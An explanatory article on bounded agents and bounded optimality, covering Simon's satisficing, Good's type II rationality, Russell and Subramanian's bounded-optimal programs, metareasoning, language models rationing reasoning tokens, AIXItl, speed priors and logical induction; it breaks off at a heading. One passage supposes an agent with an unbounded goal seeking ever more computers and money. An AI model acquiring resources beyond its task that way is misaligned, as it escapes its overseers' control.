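# Bounded agents and bounded optimisation: AI systems limited in what they can compute, represent and optimise

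## What is a bounded agent, and what can be limited?

A bounded agent is an agent with finite computation, memory or concepts. Every person, animal and computer program that makes decisions is one. The study of bounded agents began in economics and statistics in the middle of the twentieth century, when Herbert Simon, I. J. Good and others asked how people choose sensibly when they cannot work out the best choice. Computer scientists then took up the question to design programs. More recently, some AI safety researchers have proposed deliberately limiting AI systems further, hoping that a system that can compute, represent or optimise less will also do less damage. These three limits are different, and an argument for one often doesn't support the others.

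### Agents, policies and utility

In the most general sense an agent is anything that receives observations and acts on them. Russell and Subramanian, in *Provably Bounded-Optimal Agents*, put this formally. Time runs in steps. At step t the environment is in a state X(t), and the agent receives an observation O(t) that depends on that state, though it need not reveal all of it. A function f maps the history of observations to an action A(t), and the action and the current state together fix the next state:

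A(t) = f(O(0), …, O(t))

X(t+1) = fₑ(A(t), X(t))

Most of the literature calls f a policy. It is an abstract mapping, and in a real agent a program running on a physical machine has to produce it. The distinction between the mapping and the program matters because the program takes time to compute an action. The environment keeps changing during that time, and f assigns a null action to those steps.

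Recent AI agents fit this scheme with one addition. *Agency as a New Organizing Abstraction for Computer Science* (Foster, 2026) describes an agent as having four parts: a goal, a memory, an interface to an environment, and a "policy generator" that works out courses of action while the agent runs. By this definition, a language model that only turns a prompt into a reply is not an agent, but it becomes one when it runs in a loop with a goal, a memory and tools. A program that manages a computer cluster by a fixed rule is also not an agent, because its developer set the policy in advance.

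Utility is a number that expresses how much an agent prefers an outcome. When outcomes are uncertain, the usual measure of an option is its expected utility, the utility of each possible outcome x weighted by its probability p:

V = p₁u(x₁) + p₂u(x₂) + … + pₙu(xₙ)

If utility is simply money, an even chance of losing €10 or winning €20 is worth €5, and the same bet with a two-thirds chance of losing is worth nothing. John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern proved in the 1940s that an agent chooses as if maximising expected utility if its preferences meet three conditions, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Bounded Rationality* lists. The agent can rank any two gambles, and its rankings never form a cycle; it prefers no option infinitely to another; and mixing two gambles with the same third one does not change their ranking.

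Optimisation is the search through a set of options, such as moves, plans or whole programs, for one with a high score. The score may be the agent's true utility or a measurable proxy for it, and much of the worry about powerful optimisers comes from the difference between the two.

### Why no machine is perfectly rational

Russell and Subramanian define a perfectly rational agent as one that acts at every instant to maximise its expected utility, given the information it has. The agent calculates this expectation from its own beliefs, so it need not be omniscient, but the calculation must take no time. Because computation takes time, no such agent exists outside trivial environments. A weaker standard, requiring only that the agent eventually produce the choice that was right when it started thinking, is not much help. Russell and Subramanian note that a chess program meeting this standard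 will find the right move, but may take 10⁵⁰ times too long.

Simon (1978), in his Nobel lecture *Rational Decision-Making in Business Organizations*, gives a longer list of what the classical theory assumes. The agent knows all the alternatives, can compute what follows from each, is certain how it will value those consequences now and later, and can compare them on a single consistent scale, however unlike they are. Even in chess, which has fixed rules and only three possible results, the textbook method of checking every line to its end would mean evaluating more positions than there are molecules in the universe.

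Computational limits are as much a problem for belief as for choice. Standard probability theory assumes that an agent knows everything that follows logically from what it knows. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy recounts, the statistician Leonard Savage pointed out in 1967 that someone betting on a remote digit of π would have to compute the digit to comply with the theory, even if the computation cost more than the prize.

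*On the Complexity of Bayesian Signal Processing* (Liu, 2026) suggests that choosing well can be hard to compute even in small decision problems, not only in those involving huge games or remote digits. Liu fixes a decision problem with a handful of states and actions and known utilities. The chooser knows exactly how some process turns the hidden state into a signal, much as a drug regulator knows how a trial turns a drug's safety into a test result. After seeing one signal, the chooser must pick the action with the highest expected utility. Liu proves that, if P ≠ PP, a fast procedure that always picks correctly exists only when one action is best in every state, so that the signal does not matter. (P ≠ PP is an unproved assumption, weaker than the better-known P ≠ NP.) The proof builds a signal process from a logical formula, so that the better action depends on whether more than half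 of all possible inputs make the formula true. A fast way to always choose correctly would therefore be a fast way to answer that question, and none is known.

Perfect rationality is out of reach in general, including when there are only two possible signals. Even an approximation is out of reach if the guarantee must hold after every signal. But these are worst-case theorems about a single procedure that must handle every conceivable signal process. Liu shows that simple random sampling comes close to the optimum when the number of possible signals is modest and the chooser accepts a small chance of failure.

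### Three limits and one chess player

A *computation limit* is a cap on the time, memory or number of steps an agent can use. For example, a strong chess player with ten seconds per move understands the game and wants the best move, but has time to follow only a few lines of play. For a language model, one such limit is a cap on the length of its chain of thought, the intermediate reasoning it writes out before it answers. Each word the model writes takes more computation, so a model with a shorter chain does less computation on the problem.

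A *concept limit* is a cap on the complexity of the hypotheses, variables or goals an agent can represent. A second player may have all afternoon to think but no notion of pawn structure, the arrangement of pawns that decides which squares will be weak twenty moves later. They will use the time to look at more lines, but they will judge the positions at the end of them by something cruder, such as counting pieces. If they could search every line to the end of the game, the missing concept wouldn't matter, because they could identify a win without it. At any depth a real player can reach, lacking the concept makes their play much worse. Concepts and computation can partly substitute for each other, which is one reason people confuse the two limits.

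Outside chess, extra time may not help. In 1934–5 Simon studied how Milwaukee ran its playgrounds and found two officials who agreed about the programme's aims but quarrelled constantly over its budget. According to economics textbooks, they should have compared what an extra dollar would achieve in maintenance and in play supervision. They couldn't, because the public works administrator saw a playground as a green space in a crowded city, the recreation administrator saw it as a place where children played under adult guidance, and they had no common measure of what the money bought. The corresponding limit in machine learning is the hypothesis class, the set of explanations of its observations that an agent can consider. For AIXI, a mathematical ideal of an agent with unlimited computation, that class includes every computable environment. For any real system it is far smaller, and if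 the truth lies outside it, no amount of computing within it will find the truth.

An *optimisation limit* is a cap on how far an agent's choices may be selected for a high score. The third player has the time and the concepts, but is content with a good move. Simon (1953), in *A Behavioral Model of Rational Choice*, thought that people play the middle and end of a chess game in roughly this way. The player picks out some clearly won future positions, tentatively chooses a move that seems to lead to one, and goes through the opponent's replies. If any reply prevents the win, the player drops the move and tries another. If none does, the player stops searching. In two combinations about eight moves long, Simon needed to explore only about 100 lines of play for a complete analysis. A player who finds a forced mate will generally play it without looking for another.

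If the first and third players get another hour, the first, who had only ten seconds, will use it to play better, but the third, who is already content with a move, will make the same one.

A machine may need a limit on optimisation because of the Goodhart effect, in which a measured score stops tracking the intended goal when an agent optimises the score hard. A chess program that scores positions only by counting pieces will play tolerably well if it searches a little. If it searches longer for the highest count, it will find positions where it has won a queen but is about to be checkmated. More computation makes the result worse here because the program is optimising the wrong score, so limiting how hard it optimises could help where a faster machine would not.

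Simon's phrase "bounded rationality" covers all three limits. In his account they occur together, since people settle for good moves largely because they cannot compute the best ones. That is a reasonable description of people, but an engineer can impose any one of the limits without the others.

### Limits by nature, limits by design, and bounded goals

Some limits are part of the agent. Simon observed that some of what a theorist calls the environment may lie inside the organism, since its top speed and capacity to compute are as fixed as its physical surroundings when it makes a choice. People impose other limits, such as a chess clock or a rule that an AI system may run for up to ten minutes and read only one folder.

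A limit of the first kind needs no enforcement, but nobody controls it, and it changes when the hardware or the training improves. A limit by design is only as strong as whatever enforces it. Foster distinguishes what an agent can do from what it is authorised to do, so an agent may be able to delete a database without being authorised to. A rule against deletion leaves that ability intact, whereas removing the delete command from the agent's interface takes it away. Foster also distinguishes a resource limit, which an operating system enforces by killing any process that exceeds it, from a budget, which the agent considers when it plans. Budgets are more flexible and can prevent waste that a hard limit would catch too late, but they are a weak basis for a safety argument because they depend on the agent reasoning about them as its designers intended.

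Limits on an agent are different from a *bounded goal*, which is a goal that an agent can fully meet with finite effort. "Win this game" is a bounded goal, and "win as many games as possible" is not. Whether a goal is bounded doesn't determine how capable the agent is, so a grandmaster may have the first goal and a beginner the second.

The difference matters for instrumental goals, such as getting money or more computing power, which are useful for many different final goals. An agent that wants as many wins as possible can always use another computer, while one that wants a single win can in principle stop once it has won. But an agent can seldom be certain that it has succeeded. If it is maximising the probability of winning this one game, another computer may still raise that probability from 99% to 99.9%, so a bounded goal can still give the agent an open-ended reason to acquire more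 resources.

A bounded goal is easy to confuse with a limit on optimisation, as Simon's example of a house sale shows. A seller regards $15,000 as acceptable and anything above it as very satisfactory. Simon models this with a "flat" payoff that takes only three values, so that $16,000 and $25,000 count the same. He raises the objection that any sane seller would rather have $25,000. One of his replies is that offers arrive one at a time, and the seller has to accept or refuse each before seeing the next. Another is that the flat payoff may be a fair approximation to a more finely graded one. In both replies, Simon grants that the seller would like more money. Such a seller has an unbounded goal and a rule for when to stop pursuing it, while a seller who did not care about the difference would have a bounded goal. Both sellers would accept $16,000 if it were the only offer in front of them,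 but they might choose differently if they were offered $16,000 and $25,000 at the same time.

### Simon, Good and the cost of deciding

Simon called the seller's rule *satisficing*. The chooser forms an aspiration level, an idea of how good an option they ought to find, then examines options one after another and takes the first that reaches it. With experience, the level rises when good options are plentiful and falls when they are scarce, so a chooser who has aimed too high does not search for ever. In the 1953 draft, a chooser who finds nothing satisfactory can also widen the set of options under consideration. By Simon's account, his earlier work had described bounded rationality mainly as a shortfall from omniscience, and satisficing, which he published in 1955 and 1956, gave it a mechanism.

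In *Rational Decisions* (reprinted 1992), which began as a lecture to the Royal Statistical Society in September 1951, the British statistician Good treated maximising expected utility as the principle of rational behaviour, and observed that applying such rules takes time and effort. He later distinguished type I rationality, the ordinary ideal of maximising expected utility, from type II, "the maximization of expected utility taking into account deliberation costs". A type II chooser betting on a digit of π would calculate it only if the prize justified the effort. Doyle (1998), in *Bounded Rationality*, credits both men's distinctions with shaping later work in AI on programs that decide how long to think.

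The two proposals are closer than they look, and Simon himself showed that the house sale can be written as a problem of maximising returns net of search costs. His practical objection was that, to search for exactly the right length of time, the seller must estimate the costs and returns of further search, when the situation is already too complicated to calculate. Russell and Subramanian raise the same objection to type II rationality, since selecting the best sequence of computations for a decision can be harder than making the decision itself. Good's own procedure for chess was simple and nearly practical, but they judged it far from optimal. They proposed comparing whole programs in advance instead of seeking the best deliberation on each occasion. This is the idea behind bounded optimality, the property of running the best program available for a given machine and environment.

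## What counts as the best behaviour when computation is limited?

Russell and Subramanian arrived at bounded optimality by rejecting three other standards of rational behaviour. Two of them, perfect rationality and calculative rationality, ignore the time that choosing takes. A calculatively rational agent eventually produces the choice that was right when it started deciding. The third, metalevel rationality, is their term for Good's type II rationality. It accounts for the time spent choosing but requires the best computations for each decision separately. Bounded optimality instead requires the best program, because a program generates both the computations and the actions, and is what a designer controls.

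### The best program for a machine

Under tournament rules, a chess program that searches every line of play to the end loses on time. Russell and Subramanian call a policy *feasible* for a machine if some program running on that machine produces each action at the right moment. Feasibility is a much stricter requirement than computability, which requires only that some program eventually gives the answer. Perfect chess is computable, but it isn't feasible on an ordinary personal computer.

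The formal definition searches only among feasible policies. Let M be a machine and L the finite set of programs it can run. The designer does not know which environment the agent will meet, but gives each possible environment E a probability p(E). The value of a program l is the average utility U of the history that results when l runs on M:

V(l, M) = Σ p(E) · U(history of l running on M in E)

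A program is bounded-optimal if no other program in L has a higher value. Because L is finite, at least one such program exists. For example, a computer with 8 megabytes of program memory can hold 2^(2²⁶) different programs, a number about 20 million digits long, and at least one of them must have the best expected results against chess grandmasters. Russell and Subramanian did not identify which. The utility function is part of the designer's problem, and the program need not represent it.

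Suppose a machine can run either of two programs. The exact program takes 8 seconds and scores 10 points, the quick one takes 1 second and scores 7, and each second of delay subtracts 1 point. A second machine runs both programs four times faster.

| | Original machine | Four times faster |
|---|---|---|
| Exact program | 10 − 8 = 2 | 10 − 2 = 8 |
| Quick program | 7 − 1 = 6 | 7 − 0.25 = 6.75 |

The quick program is bounded-optimal on the original machine, and the exact program is bounded-optimal on the faster one. The exact program becomes better once the machine is more than 7/3 (about 2.3) times as fast as the original. Running both programs in turn does not help, because it would score 10 − 9 = 1 on the original machine. Russell and Subramanian prove that when time has a fixed cost, the best choice from a set of ready-made procedures is always the single procedure with the highest quality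 minus time cost.

A computation limit can therefore change which program is best, as well as slowing the system down. This means a well-designed system on a small machine may behave quite differently from one on a large machine.

A cap on memory can have the same effect in the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma. In each round, two players choose whether to cooperate or defect. A player always scores higher by defecting, but both score higher if both cooperate than if both defect. Perfectly rational players who know how many rounds there will be defect throughout, because nothing can punish defection in the last round. Both therefore defect there, which removes the reason to cooperate in the round before, and so on back to the start. Neyman (1985), in *Bounded Complexity Justifies Cooperation in the Finitely Repeated Prisoner's Dilemma*, replaced the players with finite automata, simple machines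 whose size is their number of internal states. An automaton with fewer states than there are rounds cannot count to the last round, so it cannot cooperate until then and defect only at the end. Cooperation can also survive between automata large enough to count the rounds, because their strategies can require sequences of moves so complicated that following them leaves too few states for counting. According to *Finitely Repeated Games with Finite Automata*, a limit on one player is enough, provided that its number of states grows more slowly than exponentially with the number of rounds. The players still maximise utility and know the game completely, but they have to choose a small enough program in advance.

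### Uncertain deadlines and the mail sorter

When a deadline is fixed and known, the best program is again a single procedure, the best one that finishes in time. When the deadline is uncertain, running several procedures in sequence can do better. Suppose that delay itself now carries no penalty, but an interruption will come at a random moment in the next 16 seconds, and the agent must then act on its best answer so far. On the original machine, the quick program alone averages about 6.6, because it fails only if the interruption comes in the first second. The exact program alone averages 5, because half the time the interruption comes before it finishes. Running the quick program and then the exact one averages about 7.9.

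Russell and Subramanian tested this on a simulated mail sorter. A neural network reads each letter's postcode, and the machine sends the letter to a bin. Slower networks read more accurately. When the next letter arrives, at an unpredictable moment, the machine must sort the current one using the best reading so far, or reject it. An algorithm took 40 networks with different running times and assembled the best sequence of them for each average arrival rate.

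The best sequence and the best single network both performed best at around six letters a minute, where the sequence scored about 7% higher on the same hardware. When letters came more slowly, the sequence gained by rejecting fewer of them, since a fast network had usually produced some answer before the interruption. Its lead also grew as arrivals became more irregular. The size of these gains depends on an accuracy curve that Russell and Subramanian assumed, in which each extra second of reading adds less accuracy than the one before. If slow networks were no more accurate than fast ones, running a second network would gain nothing.

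### Optimal up to a faster machine

Strict bounded optimality is fragile as a theoretical standard, because a program loses the title if a rival saves a single instruction. Computer scientists met a similar problem when they compared ordinary algorithms, and they usually ignore constant factors in running time. *Asymptotic bounded optimality* makes the same allowance. Let V*(l, M, n) be the lowest value that program l achieves on machine M in any environment of complexity n, and let kM be the same machine made k times faster. Then l is asymptotically bounded-optimal if there are fixed numbers k and n₀ such that, for every rival program l′ and every n above n₀,

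V*(l, kM, n) ≥ V*(l′, M, n)

The program would match any rival if its machine were k times faster, and the same k works however complex the environment becomes. In the two-program example, the exact program needs a machine twice as fast to match the quick one's score of 6. If the exact program's running time doubled with every addition to the problem while the quick one's barely grew, no fixed speed-up would be enough. The usual notion of an optimal algorithm in complexity theory is a special case, in which only correct answers count and earlier ones are worth more. Russell and Subramanian acknowledge that allowing a faster machine makes the standard mean little if k is enormous.

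The looser standard allows a *universal* program, which does well even when the designer doesn't know how time will matter. It runs the best program for a deadline of one second, then the best for two seconds, then four, eight and so on. Suppose a rival program is built for the true deadline of t seconds. The first deadline in the series that reaches t is less than 2t. Running every program up to and including that one takes less than twice its deadline, so less than 4t in all. On a machine four times faster, the universal program will have an answer at least as good as the rival's by time t.

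In a small example, three procedures take 2, 5 and 7 seconds to produce answers of quality 0.2, 0.5 and 0.7. The deadline is equally likely to fall at any point in the next 10 seconds. One of the best sequences produces an answer of quality 0.2 after 2 seconds and one of quality 0.5 after 7 seconds. The universal program, on the faster machine, reaches quality 0.2 after half a second and 0.7 after 2.75 seconds.

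If a signal announces the deadline, the universal program can stop at the signal. If instead each second of computation lowers the value of the answer, the program needs a different stopping rule. Russell and Subramanian use an aspiration level, as in satisficing, and the program stops at the first answer that reaches it. In the mail-sorting simulation, the universal program on the faster machine beat the tailored sequences in throughput and accuracy across the whole range of arrival rates. The universal program needs the fourfold speed-up because it isn't given the deadlines in advance.

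### The value of one more computation

A program can also decide how long to compute while it is running. This is *metareasoning*, reasoning about which computations to do. Its basic quantity is the *value of computation*, the expected improvement in the decision minus a penalty for the computing used. *Learning to select computations* (2017) gives the resulting rule that the agent keeps computing until no computation has a positive value, then acts.

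*Selecting Computations* (Hay, Russell and colleagues, 2014) treats the choice of whether to keep computing as a decision problem. At each point the agent can run another simulation, or stop and take the option with the highest estimated utility. Its net result is the estimated utility of that option, minus a fixed amount c for each simulation it ran.

For example, suppose one option has a known value of 0.7. The other is untried, and its success rate is equally likely to be anything between 0 and 1. After s successes in n simulations, the agent's estimate of that rate is (s + 1)/(n + 2). The estimate starts at 0.5, so an agent that runs no simulations takes the known option. One success would raise the estimate only to 2/3, still below 0.7. A single simulation therefore cannot change the choice, and its value is −c.

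Two successes would raise the estimate to 0.75. This happens one time in three and improves the result by 0.05, so the average gain is about 0.017. The agent needs the second simulation only if the first succeeds, so the simulations subtract 1.5c from that gain on average. If c is 0.005, that is 0.0075, and the plan is worth carrying out. An agent that considers only one computation ahead would overlook this plan and stop too early.

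Hay and colleagues prove that whenever the one-step rule favours more computing, the optimal policy does too, so the rule can err only by stopping too soon. They also prove that with one known option worth λ and one untried option of this kind, the optimal policy never runs more than λ(1 − λ)/c − 3 simulations, or 39 in this example. In other problems a particular decision can take arbitrarily many computations, but the average number cannot exceed the value of knowing the right answer divided by c.

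Estimating the value of a computation is itself a computation, which leads to a regress. Das (2006) describes this regress in *On Agent-Based Modeling of Complex Systems*, using the economist John Conlisk's notation. Given a problem P, the agent instead solves F(P), which is the same problem but also accounts for the computation that deliberation uses. Solving F(P) takes computation too, so the agent should solve F(F(P)), then F(F(F(P))), and so on without end. Das notes that researchers almost always stop at F(P) and assume it is good enough.

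Choosing among programs avoids the regress because the designer compares them in advance, including any that use metareasoning, so the agent doesn't have to justify its metareasoning while it is running. Suppose the designer of the two-program system considers adding a one-second check to decide which program suits the task. If the quick program is always the right one, the check lowers the score from 6 to 5, and the best program leaves it out. If the exact program sometimes scores far higher, the check may raise the average score, in which case the best program includes it.

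### Language models deciding how long to think

A language model faces a version of this problem when it must divide a limited chain of thought among several tasks. *Thinking Hard, Not Smart* (Fan, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) tested seven reasoning models on exams of 5, 10 or 20 mathematics questions. The models were given each question's point value and one budget of tokens (words or pieces of words) for the whole exam. They could skip questions or answer them in any order.

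The models mostly worked from the first question onwards. In the 20-question exams, later questions received far fewer tokens, with a rank correlation of −0.48 between position and tokens after allowing for difficulty. The correlation between tokens and points was only +0.11. In the 10-question exams, Fan and colleagues compared the questions each model worked on with those offering it the most points per token. The overlap was 0.59, the same as chance. About 32% of the tokens went to questions that the same model had failed even with up to 40,960 tokens for that question alone.

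Splitting the budget equally and asking each question separately scored 5.0 percentage points higher than letting the models allocate the budget themselves on exams with 20 questions, but 2.6 points lower on exams with five. Part of the advantage on the long exams may come from the separate prompts, which keep the questions from interfering with one another. Telling the models to plan made them spread their effort more widely, but they still did not favour the valuable questions.

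Models may use computation better if training rewards them for it. They can learn which way of thinking suits each type of problem, which avoids calculating the value of every computation. *Monitor-Generate-Verify (MGV)* (2025) traces this method to models of human strategy choice. In *Learning When to Think*, Kassenaar, Yang and François-Lavet (2026) trained a small model, with 1.5 billion parameters, to begin each answer by choosing little or no reasoning, short reasoning or long reasoning. A correct answer in either of the first two modes started with a higher reward, which shrank as the answer grew longer. Answers counted as wrong if they ran over 1,024 tokens in the first mode or 3,000 in the second.

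The trained model used 41% fewer tokens on a set of competition mathematics problems, an average of 2,811 instead of 4,796, while its accuracy fell from 79.6% to 78.2%. On easier school problems, it used 76% fewer tokens. An earlier version with two modes, trained on puzzles of uniform difficulty, ended up using the same mode every time. This is expected from the theory, because deciding how long to think is useful only when tasks differ in how much thought they need.

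Stronger models also do better with a separate step for choosing what work to do next. *Thinking Before Thinking* (2026) compares three frontier models with and without that step. The version with it did better in every matched comparison at the main budget settings, across four benchmarks. It also used more of its budget, so the gain may come partly from more computation and partly from choosing it better. The poor rationing that Fan and colleagues found looks more like a fault in how those models were trained and run than a fixed limit on language models. None of these experiments measures how far any system is from the best program its hardware could run.

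### People as bounded-optimal agents

Psychologists have applied the same idea to the human mind. In *Resource-rational analysis*, Lieder and Griffiths (2020) ask which mental strategy makes the best use of a person's limited time and cognitive resources, and treat the answer as a hypothesis about how people think. Among the strategies a brain can carry out, the resource-rational one has the highest expected utility after subtracting a penalty for the time and cognitive resources it uses.

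The approach may explain some well-known errors. For example, people's estimates tend to stay too close to the first number they hear. They might adjust that number step by step and stop when another step no longer seems worth the effort. Earlier rational models, which assumed only minimal limits on computation, could not explain such errors.

A critic might object that almost any behaviour could count as rational under a suitable choice of costs. *Advancing rational analysis to the algorithmic level* (Lieder and Griffiths, 2020), a reply to commentators, presents resource-rational analysis as a method for studying mental processes. On that reading, a model is supported when it predicts behaviour, and its costs need evidence other than the behaviour it is meant to explain.

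### Can anyone find the best program?

Das, who favours bounded optimality, concedes that it moves the burden of rationality onto the designer without removing it. For any reasonably complex task, the best program will be extremely hard to find, and it may be just as hard to prove that a given program is the best. Russell and Subramanian also expected the strict standard to be difficult to meet in larger spaces of programs. Their proofs cover agents that run fixed sequences of ready-made procedures. Lieder and Griffiths call the standard "attainable by its very definition". This is true for the machine, which can by definition run the best program, but a designer may still be unable to find that program.

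One reply is that the designer has to solve the problem only once, while an agent reasoning about its own reasoning would have to solve a similar one at every decision. Another is that the designer can settle for an approximation. Russell and Subramanian show that their simple agents' procedures can be learned. If each learned procedure is within ε of the best one with the same running time, and each estimate of quality is within δ of the truth, then with high probability the assembled program falls short of the optimum by at most ε + 2δ. But this guarantee assumes the designer already knows the running times and how likely each deadline is.

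Das's own answer is to use the best known program. If one program does better than another with the same beliefs and resources, the designer should choose it. This is sensible engineering advice, but it loses much of the definition's appeal, because there is no guarantee of how close the best known program is to the best possible one.

The result also depends on the environment the designer assumes. In the two-program example, a designer who thinks that each second of delay subtracts 1 from the score will install the quick program on the original machine. If each second really subtracts 0.25, the quick program scores 6.75, and the exact one would have scored 8. Das discusses a contest in which a simple rule of thumb matched or beat more sophisticated statistical methods. He argues that a simple rule can do this only if it is a better method of inference or already contains information about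 the environment. A rule that succeeds because of such information may do worse in other environments.

His reply is to test programs on problems as realistic as possible, in the conditions where they will be used. That reduces the risk of a wrong assumption, but it can't cover situations that nobody thought to test. Universal programs remove only the need to know how time will matter. *Intelligence Under Time Constraints* (2026) considers requests that are still changing while a language model works on them. A general-purpose agent also has to divide its resources among many tasks, so the best program overall may not be the best at any one of them.

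The definition also takes the machine as given, which is hard to justify for a system that learns. Musslick and Masís point out in *Pushing the Bounds of Bounded Optimality and Rationality* that nobody is sure what the brain's limits are or why they exist. A brain has billions of neurons working in parallel, yet a person can't follow two conversations at once. One possible reason is that both need the same language circuits, and sharing circuits makes learning faster. Practice can also loosen a limit, so the mental operations an agent performs now affect what it can do later.

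Lieder and Griffiths treat the limits as fixed in their analysis, and say it may need redoing if the limits change enough. This works when the limits change slowly, but if an agent can alter them itself, the analysis has to include them in what the agent chooses. *The Design and Composition of Structural Causal Decision Processes* (Benthall and Lujan, 2026) offers a mathematical framework for such cases, in which the agent chooses how much of a cognitive resource to use and is penalised for using it. Russell and Subramanian had earlier noted that if an agent learns and its program is too small to hold everything it will need, there may be no stable best program, and the agent will have to keep rewriting itself as its old program becomes obsolete.

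## What can an agent learn if it can consider only short or fast hypotheses?

Given enough time, an agent that can consider only short or fast hypotheses can learn to do about as well as the best of them. It can't count on finding the truth, because the real environment is usually more complex than anything in its hypothesis class. A designer who installs a program in advance has to guess which environments it will face. A learning agent can correct a bad guess, but only by switching to another hypothesis it can consider. Mathematical theories of such learning start from an agent with no limit on computation and then impose limits on it.

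### AIXI and AIXItl

Marcus Hutter proposed that unlimited agent, AIXI, in 2000. AIXI treats every program that could have produced its observations so far as a possible environment, and gives a program of ℓ bits the weight 2^(−ℓ), so a program ten bits longer than another has about a thousandth of its weight. The value of a policy p is the total reward R that p would collect in each possible environment q, multiplied by the weight of q and added up:

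V(p) = Σ 2^(−ℓ(q)) · R(p, q)

AIXI follows the policy with the highest value, where value is a sum over candidate environments. No program can compute this sum exactly, because some candidates run forever without producing an output and no general method identifies them. A computer can approach the right action by running more candidates for longer, but as Hutter explains in *Universal Algorithmic Intelligence*, it can never confirm that it has found that action. *On the Computability of AIXI* (2015) considers the easier task of coming within a small margin of the best value, since checking whether two actions are exactly equal in value is a waste of effort.

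AIXItl is Hutter's computable version of AIXI. It limits programs for choosing actions to l bits in length (a concept limit) and t steps per decision (a computation limit). The standard for judging those programs is still V, which covers every computable environment.

Since AIXItl cannot compute V, each candidate program has to output an estimate of its own future reward along with its action. A useless program could win by always giving an enormous estimate, so AIXItl admits only programs with a proof that their estimates never exceed V. Such proofs exist because every environment adds zero or more to the sum. A program that adds up only the terms it has time for may give an estimate that is too low, but never one that is too high. The algorithm then runs as follows:

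1. Write out every string of a fixed length l_P, and keep those that are valid proofs of this kind, together with the programs they concern.
2. Discard programs longer than l bits.
3. At each decision, run every remaining program for up to t steps. If a program has not finished, set its estimate to zero.
4. Take the action of the program with the highest estimate, observe the result, and return to step 3.

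Checking the proofs takes on the order of l_P² · 2^(l_P) steps, but the agent does this only once. Each decision then takes on the order of 2^l · t steps. If l is 100 bits, about enough for twelve characters of text, the agent may have to run 10³⁰ programs per decision.

Hutter proves that in every situation AIXItl's estimate is at least as high as that of any program within the caps that has a short enough proof. This kind of optimality is weaker than it sounds, because it compares programs' justified estimates rather than their results. A program that acts well but can't justify a high estimate will never be selected. AIXItl may also switch programs halfway through a plan, so the new one has to continue a strategy it would not have started.

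### Penalising slow hypotheses

A short program can be slow, as codebreaking shows. In the RSA encryption system, anyone who knows the two prime factors of a public number can read the messages. A program that finds the factors and then decrypts is very short, so AIXI would need few observations to learn it. But the program is extremely slow, and Hutter concedes that no practical set-up time would let AIXItl find the factors.

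Jürgen Schmidhuber's speed prior, a rule for prediction, penalises slow hypotheses directly. It starts from the postulate, given in *The New AI*, that the total prior probability of everything that no method can compute within time t should be at most proportional to 1/t. According to *Algorithmic Theories of Everything*, only continuations with fast programs stay probable as a sequence grows longer.

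Filan, Hutter and Leike analysed a close variant in *Loss Bounds and Time Complexity for Speed Priors* (2016). A program of ℓ bits that takes t steps to produce the data has weight 2^(−ℓ)/t, so doubling the running time halves the weight, as does adding one bit. For example, AIXI's rule gives a 20-bit program about a million times the weight of a 40-bit program, but the speed prior gives them equal weight if the shorter one needs 2³⁰ steps (about a billion) and the longer one needs 2¹⁰ (about a thousand). AIXItl ignores running time unless a program reaches the cap, in which case it disregards the program's output. Either way, limiting computation changes which hypotheses count as simple. Sunehag similarly notes in *From Grind to Grasp* (2026) that an output with a short but slow program can need a much longer description once computation is capped.

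Filan and colleagues prove that the variant of Schmidhuber's prior predicts well if the data come from a source that a fast program can estimate. On such a deterministic sequence, the number of errors grows at most with the logarithm of the sequence's length, so squaring the length roughly doubles the bound. Computing the variant takes doubly exponential time in general, and exponential time on sequences that a fast program can generate. Schmidhuber's original prior is quicker to compute, but their proof that it predicts well covers only deterministic sequences.

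### When the truth is outside the hypothesis class

The standard guarantee for Bayesian learning assumes that the true environment is one of the learner's hypotheses. If that environment has prior weight w, the learner always assigns the observations at least w times their true probability. Its total excess error, measured in bits, is therefore at most log₂(1/w), however long it predicts. If w is zero, the bound is infinite, so it guarantees nothing.

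Suppose a coin is fair, but a learner considers only the hypotheses that it lands heads 90% of the time and that it lands heads 10% of the time. Each head multiplies the odds in favour of the first hypothesis by nine, and each tail divides them by nine. After 10,000 tosses, a lead of 100 for heads or tails is common, and the learner will then be practically certain of one hypothesis, at odds of 9¹⁰⁰ to 1. When the lead eventually reverses, the learner will become just as certain of the other.

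A real agent's hypothesis class leaves out its true environment because the agent is part of that environment. An agent that predicts by running every hypothesis in its class does more computation than any one of them, so none of them can simulate a world that contains the agent. AIXI has the same problem when it meets another AIXI, since its class contains only computable environments and the other agent is not computable. Meulemans, Nasser and colleagues (2025), in *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence*, use the term "grain of truth" for the condition that the class includes the true environment. When this condition holds, Bayesian predictions converge on the true probabilities even if the future differs from the past. The condition is hard to satisfy when several agents are learning about one another.

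### Logical induction

*Logical Induction* (Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues, 2016) dropped the requirement that beliefs obey the laws of probability at every moment. Those laws would require an agent to be certain of mathematical truths it has not had time to work out, as Savage's bet on a digit of π showed.

Mercier, Lopez-Wild and Spiegel (2026), in *At the Edge of Putnam's Program*, proved that no computable agent can meet this standard for arithmetic, because no computable function both gives every theorem probability 1 and correctly adds the probabilities of incompatible statements. A program can at best approach such a function in the limit, with no way to compute how close it is.

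Logical induction treats beliefs as prices in a market. A share in a sentence is worth $1 if the sentence is true and nothing if it is false. The agent's probability for the sentence on day n is the share's price that day. Meanwhile, a slow process proves theorems one after another. A trader is any polynomial-time strategy for buying and selling shares, and it exploits the market if its possible gains are unbounded but its possible losses are bounded. The *logical induction criterion* is that no such trader exploits the market.

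Suppose the agent always prices "the nth digit of π is a 7" at 20 cents. A trader can sell a share on each of many digits, taking in 20 cents each time and paying out an average of 10. If the trader waits for earlier bets to resolve before risking more, its losses stay bounded and its profit grows without limit. If the price were stuck at 5 cents, another trader could profit by buying. The price therefore has to settle near 10 cents, unless some efficient method predicts the digits better than chance.

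*A Formal Approach to the Problem of Logical Non-Omniscience* (2017) states the main theorem, that some computable agent meets the criterion for any process that supplies the proofs. This doesn't conflict with the result of Mercier and colleagues, because the agent's beliefs are fully consistent only in the limit. At any finite time they may contain errors, but none that an efficient trader can exploit for ever.

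Levine (2026), in *Math for AI safety*, suggests using a logical inductor when one program has to deal with another whose code it can read. A program that cooperates only after proving that the other will cooperate has no probability to act on while it searches for the proof. A logical inductor could assign a probability to the other program cooperating long before that search finished.

### Bounded inductive rationality

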